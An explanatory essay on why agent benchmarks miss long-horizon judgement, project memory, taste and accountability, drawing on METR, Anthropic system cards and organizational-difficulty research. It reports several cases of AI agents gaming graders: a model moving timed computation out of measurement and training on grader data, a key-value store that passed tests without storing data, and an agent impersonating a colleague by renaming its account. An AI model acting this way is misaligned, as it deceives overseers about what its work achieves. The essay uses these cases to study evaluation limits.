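# Why long-horizon judgement, accountability and project memory are hard to measure with benchmarks

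## What benchmarks measure and what a continuing job requires

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A growing share of benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or email. The best agents now score near the top of many of these tests. However, both the companies that build agents and independent researchers report that they still fall short of a good employee when they have to choose what to work on, remember a project's history, learn good judgement from feedback or answer for results. These abilities may depend on things that any fixed test has to leave out, in which case no benchmark will ever measure them, or it may be that nobody has built a good enough test yet.

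### The parts of an agent benchmark

Suppose a company's website lets customers download their orders as a spreadsheet, and the export button stops working. To turn the repair into a benchmark task, a test designer can use a customer's bug report as the instruction. The task starts from a frozen copy of the website's code from just before a human programmer fixed the fault. The agent also needs tools, such as a command line for reading and editing files and running the program. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, supplies these tools along with standing instructions and any stored notes. It returns the result of each action to the model until the agent stops or runs out of time.

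The last part is the grader, which turns the agent's output into a score. Here it is a program that runs the website's automated tests. The export test, which failed before, must now pass, and the other tests must still pass. (For work that no program can check, the grader may be another model or a person.) The repair earns one point or none, and a model's developer announces the average over a few hundred such tasks as a percentage. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, works this way, using real bug reports from open-source projects. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly full marks in two years. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores get this high.

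An average success rate can hide a lot of variation. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do on their own, runs every task six times because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

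METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time human experts need to complete the task. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

METR designs its tasks to be low-context, so that a capable newcomer can do them from the instructions alone. Much ordinary work is high-context, meaning that a person who knows the project can do it much faster or better. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon corresponds to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours, and that an experienced member of the team would get more done in that time.

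### What a job adds

Anthropic's essay describes how its employees take on more responsibility as they gain experience. Early on, they carry out tasks that somebody else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, as when a manager asks them to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, answering questions such as "What should the team build next quarter?"

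Anthropic places its Claude models well up this ladder but not at the top. In one experiment, it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the result the weak supervisor reached alone and the strong model's result after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, over 800 hours of combined running time and at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric before the agents started, so the experiment shows strong performance on the middle step of the ladder but provides no evidence either way about the top step.

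Work near the top of the ladder requires several abilities that the export-button task does not. One is proactive task selection, which means noticing and choosing worthwhile work that nobody has asked for. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang gives the example of a request for a small command-line calculator. An agent that also builds an automated test suite and a crash-reporting system wastes everyone's time if the calculator is a private script, but leaving out the test suite is negligent if the company plans to release the calculator to users. The instruction is identical in both cases, so the right choice depends on knowing what the project is for. A senior engineer finds that out before writing any code, by reading documents, asking questions and talking to colleagues.

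Project memory means remembering a project's past decisions, the reasons for them and whether they still apply, and using that knowledge correctly. People tend to overlook whether a decision still applies. Suppose the export file separates its columns with semicolons because one customer's accounting software required it, and that customer left a year ago. A programmer who remembers only the rule will keep preserving a format that no one needs.

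Taste is good judgement in open-ended choices where no rule gives the right answer and the outcome is not yet known. For example, an engineer who has spent three days on one theory about why a network is slow must decide whether to give it a fourth day or drop it. In research, Anthropic says taste includes choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, and sensing when an approach has reached a dead end. The company thinks people are better at this than AI for now.

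Long-horizon judgement means making decisions whose quality shows only in much later results. For example, a team may pick a database for a new product in an afternoon and learn whether it chose well two years later, when traffic has grown tenfold. This is easy to confuse with the time horizon, which measures how long tasks take an expert. A task can take an expert sixteen hours and still be graded within a minute.

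Unlike these skills, accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. An engineer whose update takes down the payments page has to explain it to her manager, and she may lose the right to release code without a review. A test can record whether an agent reports its mistakes honestly, but a test of the agent alone does not include the manager or the consequences.

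### High scores and a sceptical staff

Anthropic's release documents for Claude Mythos Preview show how far test scores and workplace judgement can diverge. The company offered the model only to selected partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, is the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks, including whether it could automate AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for this as a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

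For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a suite of automated research tasks. The table shows Mythos Preview's results on five of them and, for each, the score Anthropic treats as equal to a stated number of hours of skilled human work.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Equivalent human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program for specialized chips | 399 times faster | 300 times = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error; lower is better) | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
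| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 52 times faster | above 4 times = 4–8 hours |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 30.87 | above 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview's compiler score falls short of the 40-hour mark, although Anthropic writes that the model exceeds the top human thresholds on all the tasks. Still, the suite had clearly stopped being useful for its purpose. Some attempts also showed how narrow a grader's definition of success can be. In the language-model task, the model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so almost no time was recorded. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores, and its staff checked the best results by hand.

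Anthropic also surveyed 18 people on whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, a grade the company calls L4. One thought it could, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on the scaffold. Respondents said its major weaknesses compared with an L4 included managing itself through week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, taste, verification, following instructions, and epistemics (roughly, how well its confidence matches its evidence).

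The two findings do not contradict each other. Anthropic built the suite to rule out a capability. A model that could transform AI research would surely manage these tasks, so failing them is good evidence that a model lacks that capability. Passing them shows only that a model meets one necessary condition, so the suite cannot rule out the capability once models pass.

The listed weaknesses also differ in kind. Organizational priorities and taste matter at the top of the responsibility ladder, where instructions run out, while following instructions is at the bottom and is routinely tested by benchmarks. Verification can be as quick as checking whether a function exists, but checking whether a research conclusion holds may take weeks. Some of the gap between Mythos Preview and a junior colleague therefore came from ordinary unreliability, which better versions of familiar tests might well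 detect.

Anthropic relied partly on the survey, but said the main reason for its decision was that staff had used the model heavily in their daily work and it did not seem close to substituting for them, especially for senior researchers. The official responsible for the safety policy reached this view by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic describes the view as informed but concedes that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does so well on any task that is defined clearly enough, and has a checkable enough answer, to serve as a formal test. The card gives examples of failed work instead of a measurement. This is awkward for a safety decision, because an outsider who doubts the judgement cannot check it by recomputing a score.

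### How far the survey can be trusted

One "yes" among 18 respondents is a weak measurement. Even if the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's research staff, which the company does not claim, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of "yes" answers would run from well below 1% to about 27%. The survey was also internal to the company that built the model. The question sets a high bar, and a "no" is little guide to how far below it the model falls.

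Anthropic also held no follow-up conversations with respondents this time. It suspected that they would have lowered the numbers, as they had in the previous round, when some people turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) questions that earlier round, a survey of 16 staff about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, for nearly the opposite reason. The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, which covers everything from impossible to nearly even. Anthropic said in the questionnaire that it would use the survey to rule a danger level in or out, and it followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a more capable model. After those conversations, fifteen respondents put the chance below 50% and one had never answered the question directly. METR accepted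 the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it needed outside evidence to do so.

METR was criticising the older survey, and not all of its criticisms apply to the newer one. Skipping the follow-up removed one possible source of pressure on Anthropic's staff, but it also left the misunderstandings that the follow-up was meant to clear up. The published result doesn't show which effect was larger.

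Later in April, Anthropic included an extended survey about Mythos Preview in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, respondents gave the model a roughly even chance of completing ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it would probably complete week-long tasks with a defined scope. If that reading is right, the result is more informative than the original count, because the two kinds of task last equally long and the difference must come from the ambiguity.

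Anthropic had dropped the survey by the end of May. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the company ran no new one because it judged the model less capable than Mythos Preview and considered the earlier conclusions still applicable. Anthropic also stopped reporting the automated research tasks and announced that it would use more direct measures of how much AI speeds up its researchers. That shift is visible in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released on 1 September 2026. Daily use by staff remains the most significant factor in the decision about replacement.

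Anthropic also has a new internal test, CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date and asks it to diagnose a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects that a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. CoBench includes much of the context that a test like SWE-bench leaves out, but it doesn't test the choice of problem, because an engineer has already decided that the fault was worth investigating. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below another model, Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work, and the test does not resolve that discrepancy.

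METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found a similar split. The model did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on similar tasks. It performed below expert level on the tests that required the most judgement, an open-ended research report and a set of conceptual arguments.

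## What is lost when real work is turned into a test task

Most agent benchmarks start from work that people were once paid to do. Designers have to simplify that work so that many AI systems can attempt it under equal conditions. There is a sound reason for every simplification, and an invented job can illustrate what each simplification removes.

### Three months with a data pipeline

Maya, a data engineer at a chain of bicycle shops, looks after its data pipeline from January to March. A data pipeline is software that collects records from several systems, cleans them and loads them into shared tables. Maya's runs every night and collects sales from the shops' tills, payments from a card processor and stock levels from the warehouse. The finance team uses the tables to calculate monthly revenue, and the buyers use them to decide how many bicycles to order.

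In January Maya notices that the pipeline counts some returned bicycles twice. Nobody has complained, but she fixes this before starting on the faster loading program that the buyers want. In early March the finance director tells her that February's revenue looks about 4% too low, and she traces the problem to an old rule. The pipeline discards every till record with the code "GC", which used to mean that a customer had bought a gift card. Finance does not count that money as revenue until the customer spends the card. Two shops have since installed new tills that use the same code when a customer pays with a gift card, so the pipeline is discarding sales that do count as revenue.

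Maya needs the finance director's approval to change the revenue table because the company's auditors rely on it. While she waits, the card processor announces a new file format. She also has to choose between a quick exception for the two shops and a slower redesign of how the pipeline reads till codes. She won't know whether she chose well until the autumn, when the other shops get new tills. The finance director asks why nobody caught the error and wants a weekly check of the figures until he trusts them again.

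A benchmark designer cannot use all of this, so he picks the revenue fault. He first sets the goal by instructing the agent to find out why February's revenue is too low and correct the table. All agents now attempt the same task, which makes their scores comparable. However, the test no longer measures proactive task selection, so an agent that would never have noticed the double-counted returns can still get full marks.

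Next he puts the pipeline's code, the till records, finance's definition of revenue and the till supplier's release notes in one folder. Without them, an agent might fail because it lacked a fact it had no way to learn. Maya had to work out that the tills had changed and whom to ask about it. The folder also removes most of the need for project memory. It holds a handful of documents, all of them relevant, whereas Maya faced years of code and messages with no sign of which old decision had stopped making sense.

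The test environment has no finance director, so the designer gives the agent authority to change the revenue table. The agent therefore never has to recognize that a correction needs someone else's approval, which is one part of accountability.

He then gives every agent the same copy of the company's systems as they stood on 3 March, so that a model released next year will face exactly the same data as this year's. The copy stays at that date, so the new file format never arrives and autumn never comes. Whether an agent chooses the quick exception or the redesign, nobody finds out which was better, so the task provides no evidence about long-horizon judgement.

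The automatic grader compares the corrected table with the right totals. It is cheap and quick, and it applies the same check to every agent. But a clear repair earns the same point as one that just adds the missing money to February and leaves March wrong. Maya needs taste to pick a repair that her colleagues can accept, and the score doesn't measure it.

Finally, the designer resets everything after each run so that the next attempt does not begin with a table that the previous one already corrected. But Maya got better at the job because she remembered in March what had gone wrong in January, and the finance director's weekly check was a response to an earlier failure. After a reset, an agent cannot learn from months of feedback, and its poor work has no consequences for its next attempt.

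The test task keeps perhaps two hours of real, useful fault-finding. Whether the score means anything beyond that depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people claim it measures. The task may be an excellent test of finding faults in data code but a poor test of looking after a pipeline. The loss might still be harmless, though. Employers give job applicants short exercises because they expect people who do well on them to cope with the rest of the job too. If the same held for AI agents, a high score on the two-hour task would be a fair guide to how they would handle the three months of work.

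### What an insider knows

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's time horizon, defines context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. In the paper's example, the programmer who maintains a software package may guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs and know where in the code to look. She may also know the organization's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix.

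The researchers compared people who knew a codebase well with people who were new to it. They took five recent issues from a code repository that METR staff maintained, recorded how long the maintainers needed, and paid skilled outside contractors to attempt the same work. The comparison covers only four pieces of work. On three of them, the maintainers needed five minutes each, while the contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes. On the fourth, the maintainers needed 20 minutes and the contractor 113. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long.

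Four comparisons are too few to give a precise ratio. Part of the extra time on a five-minute issue goes to reading instructions and finding one's way around, which takes about as long on any issue and so would raise the ratio less on a longer one. But the smallest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor who took 113 minutes produced a fix that the maintainers would not have accepted without changes.

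The researchers tested agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. The maintainers finished it in under five minutes, a contractor took more than an hour and a half, and the agents failed in all of about 30 attempts. The contractors often did not know the project's tools, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase.

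These results are part of the reason METR compares its time horizons with the work of a newcomer. They also show that a task's length depends on whose time the researcher measures. SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have checked for faulty tasks, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors spent 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" group.

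SWE-bench Verified gives a model the same files a maintainer would see, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calls the setup realistic for that reason. But a maintainer reads those files with knowledge gained from years of work on the project, which the model lacks.

Agents may be able to acquire context for themselves. Kwa and colleagues point out that new employees often begin to produce value after about a month, so an agent capable of month-long tasks might learn how a company works as they do. This is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it because their tasks require little context and the longest take a person about 30 hours.

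### Messier tasks

Real work differs from test tasks in more than context, and Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the other differences. They listed 16 properties, called messiness factors, that they expected to make real tasks harder than those in their suite. One factor is whether the task comes from real life without simplification. Others include whether it uses up a limited resource, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, whether the situation is novel, whether the surroundings change and whether several parties have to coordinate in real time. Two contractors and a researcher labelled each task, and its messiness score is the number of factors present.

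The tasks were fairly clean. Their messiness scores averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none was above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of similar length, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounts for only about a quarter of the variation that task length leaves unexplained. The researchers also warn that they chose the messiness factors partly because they thought these would be hard for the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect.

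Yet agents improved just as fast on the messier tasks, which counts against the view that they improve only on tidy exercises. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau.

The difference between tidy and messy work still matters, because agents that improve at the same pace from a lower starting point remain behind. Very roughly, one extra point of messiness lowered success rates by as much as agents gained in six months. The scale also stops at 8, every task had an automatic grader, and no task involved working with another person. Maya's job lies outside that range, and the trend within it is weak evidence of the pace of progress beyond it.

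In a later METR note, one of the paper's main authors asks what a three-year time horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without help. He concludes that there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks includes ongoing interaction with a human.

### Difficulty that comes from the organization

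Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) use organization theory in *Harder Than the Task* to describe what a solitary test task leaves out. They call a task technically difficult when it is hard even for someone who has a clear objective, the necessary inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty arises when a person has to find those things or get them from others. In their example, a human resources employee must determine the official start dates of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential.

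The two kinds of difficulty vary independently. An engineer with a complete specification can have a very hard problem to solve without needing anyone's help. Maya's correction is easy for anyone who already knows how revenue is defined and what the till codes mean, and who has the director's approval.

Barres and colleagues divide the organizational conditions of work into six dimensions. The table shows how each one applies to the pipeline and how many of the 522 benchmarks are claimed to include it.

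| Dimension | What it covers | Example from Maya's job | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other people's activities | Finance cannot close the month until the table is right | 19 |
| Information structure | Who holds the relevant knowledge, and whether sources agree | Shop managers know that the tills have changed | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or override | The finance director must approve the correction | 27 |
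| Temporal structure | When and in what order things must happen | Maya has to wait for approval with a deadline ahead | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether people's aims agree, and what their actions cost or earn them | The buyers want speed and finance wants accuracy | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | The card processor announces a new file format | 45 |

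The 522 benchmarks are ones the field pays attention to, taken from two public indices, conference papers that received special recognition, and the release documents of five large AI companies. Only 118 of them, or 23%, claim any of the six dimensions as part of their tasks, environment or grading, and about half of those claim just one. Only 81 go further and report a separate result for the dimension, which lets a reader tell whether an agent failed at the technical work or at dealing with the organization. Yet 312 of the papers mention at least one dimension somewhere, so designers evidently know about these conditions and mostly leave them out.

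Even benchmarks presented as covering a dimension tend to cover it narrowly. They usually reduce authority to a written policy or a request for the user's confirmation. Of the 66 benchmarks with an information structure, only four have colleagues who hold the necessary knowledge.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels. It read each benchmark's paper and the researchers' definitions, and had to support every positive label with an exact quotation, which the researchers then searched for in the text. It did not examine the tasks or their code, so it will have missed any condition that a designer built in but did not write about. When the researchers repeated the labelling for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the claims. This shows that the model is consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes both times. Two of the four authors also work at Mercor, which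 sells evaluation work and could benefit if AI developers decide that they need new kinds of tests. The 23% figure is an estimate that depends on strict definitions. For example, a large pile of documents does not count as scattered information if the agent can open all of them itself.

The count also suggests that these conditions can be tested, although few such tests have become prominent. Only one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 is presented as testing an organizational dimension, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026, though part of the rise reflects a growing preference for agent benchmarks in the indices. The researchers also labelled a separate group of 523 conference benchmarks, which they chose because they looked organizational or were based on games, and 402 of these are presented as testing at least one dimension.

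Barres and colleagues acknowledge that holding organizational conditions constant can be essential for identifying technical ability, which is a good defence of the simpler approach. If one agent worked with a helpful finance director and another with an obstructive one, we could learn little about the agents from the difference in their scores. But designers can hold conditions constant by giving every agent the same director, so this argument does not justify leaving the director out.

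A designer can also keep the technical problem fixed and change the organization around it. τ²-bench (Barres et al.), a customer-service benchmark, compares agents that solve a problem alone with agents that must guide a simulated user through it. The success rate dropped by 18% for GPT-4.1 and by 25% for o4-mini when they had to guide the user. The comparison isolates this organizational difficulty fairly well, but a language model plays the user, and researchers have not settled whether simulated people are valid substitutes for real ones.

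### Passing the test without doing the job

Even if a test task restored the colleagues, approvals and changing conditions of real work, it would still need a grader, and an agent can satisfy a grader without doing what anyone wanted. One agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when it was requested.

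*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case, taken from earlier work, to distinguish two gaps that would have to be closed separately. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever its users put into it, and the researchers admit they would not have thought to either. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and those in the real world, where users store values that no formula can predict ("model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model).

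In the researchers' notation, a program P passes when an evaluator E accepts it against the requirements R under the environment model M, or E(P, R, M) = pass. The expression leaves out what people intend, I, and the real world, W. Even a mathematical proof that P meets R under M would therefore not show that R matches I or that M matches W. In the pipeline task, the instruction to correct February's figure is part of R, while Maya's wish for March to be right as well is part of I. The frozen copy, in which two shops have new tills, is M, and the autumn, when all the shops have them, is part of W.

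Mathematics has a version of the same problem, even though it has a strict grader in Lean, a program that checks proofs against precise rules of logic. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, and the version that Lean had accepted. The researchers who compared them found that in one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so proved a weaker result. Lean had therefore checked a different argument from the written one, though the researchers did not conclude that the written proof was wrong.

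Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap has closed. People can often recognize bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it. They change their minds about what they want after using a system, and they cannot list every condition that might matter. Tests can still be improved. A designer who fills the test with random values will catch the database trick, but he cannot know whether he has caught every trick of its kind. A passing score therefore needs an occasional check by someone who knows what the work is for.

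### What maintainers do with passing code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes such a check on SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into main means accepting it into the official version. METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 changes written by agents. The agents used five models, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and METR told them to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

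Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR treats that rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic grader.

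Some changes were rejected because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. The tests had failed to enforce what the project plainly required, and Krentsel and colleagues think designers can in principle eliminate that kind of failure. Other changes worked but were rejected because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such code can pass every test and still be hard for the next person to maintain.

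METR may have overstated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. It checked this assumption on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. Correcting for that rate made little difference, but with so few issues the true rate could be as high as about 19%, which would shrink the gap.

METR does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review, and METR thinks that better instructions would resolve many of the complaints about quality. The study is mainly evidence about how to read a score. If a model passes 60% of the tests, it does not follow that 60% of its changes are usable as they stand. As with messiness, the lower level of performance is well supported, but the evidence for slower improvement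 is much weaker. Scores under maintainer review rose about 10 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference became small and statistically insignificant when METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release.

### Whatever a program can grade, a model can practise

The use of an automatic grader also affects what models learn before anyone tests them. AI companies train models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A benchmark's automatic grader is the same type of program, so the METR note argues that any task a program can grade can become a training environment. It adds that a gradable task will overstate real-world performance unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and that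 building such a task is hard.

Even if nobody cheats, scores on the test may rise faster than the ability to do the job. A company that has never seen the bicycle-shop task can build thousands of other broken pipelines, each with a tidy folder of documents and a known set of correct totals, and its model will become very good at repairing them. It is harder to train the model this way on decisions like Maya's choice to fix the returns before starting on the loading program, because no program can look up the right answer. Similarly, if every applicant has spent a year practising a hiring exercise, success on it is no longer a sign of the other abilities the employer is looking for.

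Publishing a benchmark can strengthen the effect. Barres and colleagues note that once the field can measure something, AI companies can make it a priority and work to raise the score.

We can infer the direction of the error from this argument, but not its size. Practice on gradable tasks may carry over to other work, and an agent that has traced thousands of faults could well become better at spotting them unprompted. METR found equal progress on messier tasks, which is mildly encouraging, although a program graded those tasks too. Some gradable tasks are also impractical for training. For example, a model gets far fewer attempts to learn from if a simulated job takes days to run than if it is a two-hour repair.

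Epoch AI's benchmark team is more optimistic and thinks that more expensive benchmarks can keep up with the agents. Money can restore much of what the pipeline task lost. A designer can pay people to play the finance director and the shop managers, hire maintainers to review the repairs, and write new tasks when companies have trained on the old kind. Tests that restore realistic materials already do some of this. Money helps less when the evidence takes time to arrive. If the value of Maya's redesign becomes clear only after the remaining shops change their tills, the designer must either wait for the autumn or simulate it, and the simulation will include only the difficulties he thought of.

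## Why long tasks give few results, and give them late

A test designer who waits until autumn to see how Maya's redesign turns out has one result after half a year. That is little evidence about an agent, and getting more is expensive.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent completes seven of ten long projects. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 89% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The agent may fail more often than it succeeds, or it may be almost reliable enough to work unsupervised. Even with 70 successes in 100 runs, the interval would run from about 60% to 78%.

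Comparing two agents takes many more runs. Say one truly succeeds 60% of the time and the other 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and they accept a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of runs each agent needs is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that match those two requirements. At $1,000 a run, about the price of a later experiment in which an agent had to publish an app, the bill comes to about $350,000 per agent. Large differences are much cheaper to detect. Telling 60% from 80% takes about 80 runs each.

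Published rankings are often based on few tasks. Google's benchmark of Android programming has 30. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists pass rates of 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (interval 24% to 56%) and 28% for GPT-6 Astra (interval 13% to 42%). A full run with Sonnet cost about $1,575. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might separate them better than the overlapping intervals suggest, but their order is far from certain.

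### Why related tasks count for less

These calculations assume that results are independent, but results from tasks in the same project are not. If an agent misunderstands Maya's till codes, that one mistake will make February's revenue wrong, then March's, and probably the sales report for the buyers as well.

Statisticians correct for correlation between tasks from the same project with the effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here n is the total number of tasks, m is the number of tasks per project, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same project. The effective sample size equals the number of tasks when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of projects when ρ is 1, because an agent then passes or fails each project as a whole.

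One benchmark of office work, described in a later section, has 91 tasks in four projects, or about 23 per project. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 91 / (1 + 21.75 × 0.2), so the 91 tasks provide as much information as about 17 independent ones. A score of 70% would then have an interval from about 46% to 86%, compared with 60% to 78% if all 91 tasks were independent. The result depends heavily on the correlation, and a value of 0.05 would give an effective sample of about 44. At 0.2, however, adding tasks to the same four projects could never raise the effective sample above 20, so the designer would need to add new projects, which take the most work to create.

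Repeating a task helps even less. METR's GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed another third. If we assume a success rate of 50% on the rest, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about 0.67. METR's six runs per task then give about as much information about the agent's general success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks would.

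Reliable human completion times are also hardest to get for the longest tasks. METR averages the times of the experts who succeed. A single attempt at a 30-hour task takes most of a working week, and if it fails, it adds no time to the average. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

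### Results that arrive after the decision

Even a designer with an unlimited budget has to wait for some results, and by then it may be unclear what caused them. Suppose Maya chose the redesign in March and the pipeline runs smoothly in October. The redesign may have been a good idea, but the pipeline might also run smoothly because a colleague rewrote the loading program in June, or because the till supplier fixed its codes before the other shops got their new tills. Working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a result is called the credit assignment problem.

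Nobody can run the same autumn twice, with and without a redesign, to see whether the redesign helps. A designer could compare many companies instead. But if a redesign raises the chance of a trouble-free autumn from 60% to 70%, the same calculation as before shows that detecting the benefit reliably takes about 350 companies that redesign and 350 that don't.

By the time the result arrives, the agent that made the decision may also be out of use. Claude Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's newest Opus model in April 2026, but by late September the company had released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a choice that Opus 4.7 made in April can't be judged until October, the result comes too late to help anyone decide whether to use that model.

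A single pass or fail becomes less informative as a task gets longer, so researchers have mostly turned to grading individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found this pattern in both training and evaluation. In Maya's case, a grader might give marks in March for a clear plan, a test of the new till codes and a note to the finance director.

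Marks for intermediate steps arrive on time, but they reflect the grader's prediction of what will matter months later. A thorough redesign could earn full marks and still turn out to be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues also warn that the step-level signals used in training and in evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress. A model could then improve on both while the eventual results stayed the same.

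### Long runs and consequential runs

A run can be long without containing many decisions that matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

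Measures of length can therefore mislead. An agent that keeps failing can turn a task that needs twenty operations into a run of eighty, which makes the test look more demanding than it was. A designer can also make a test longer by putting easy tasks in a row. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A short task can also have lasting effects, since a quick choice of database can matter to a project for years.

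The same researchers traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that caused each failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A final score would have shown only the failure. These figures need some caution because a language model assigned the labels and many of the runs had only about ten steps. Human annotators had earlier marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these the model placed the first error at an earlier step.

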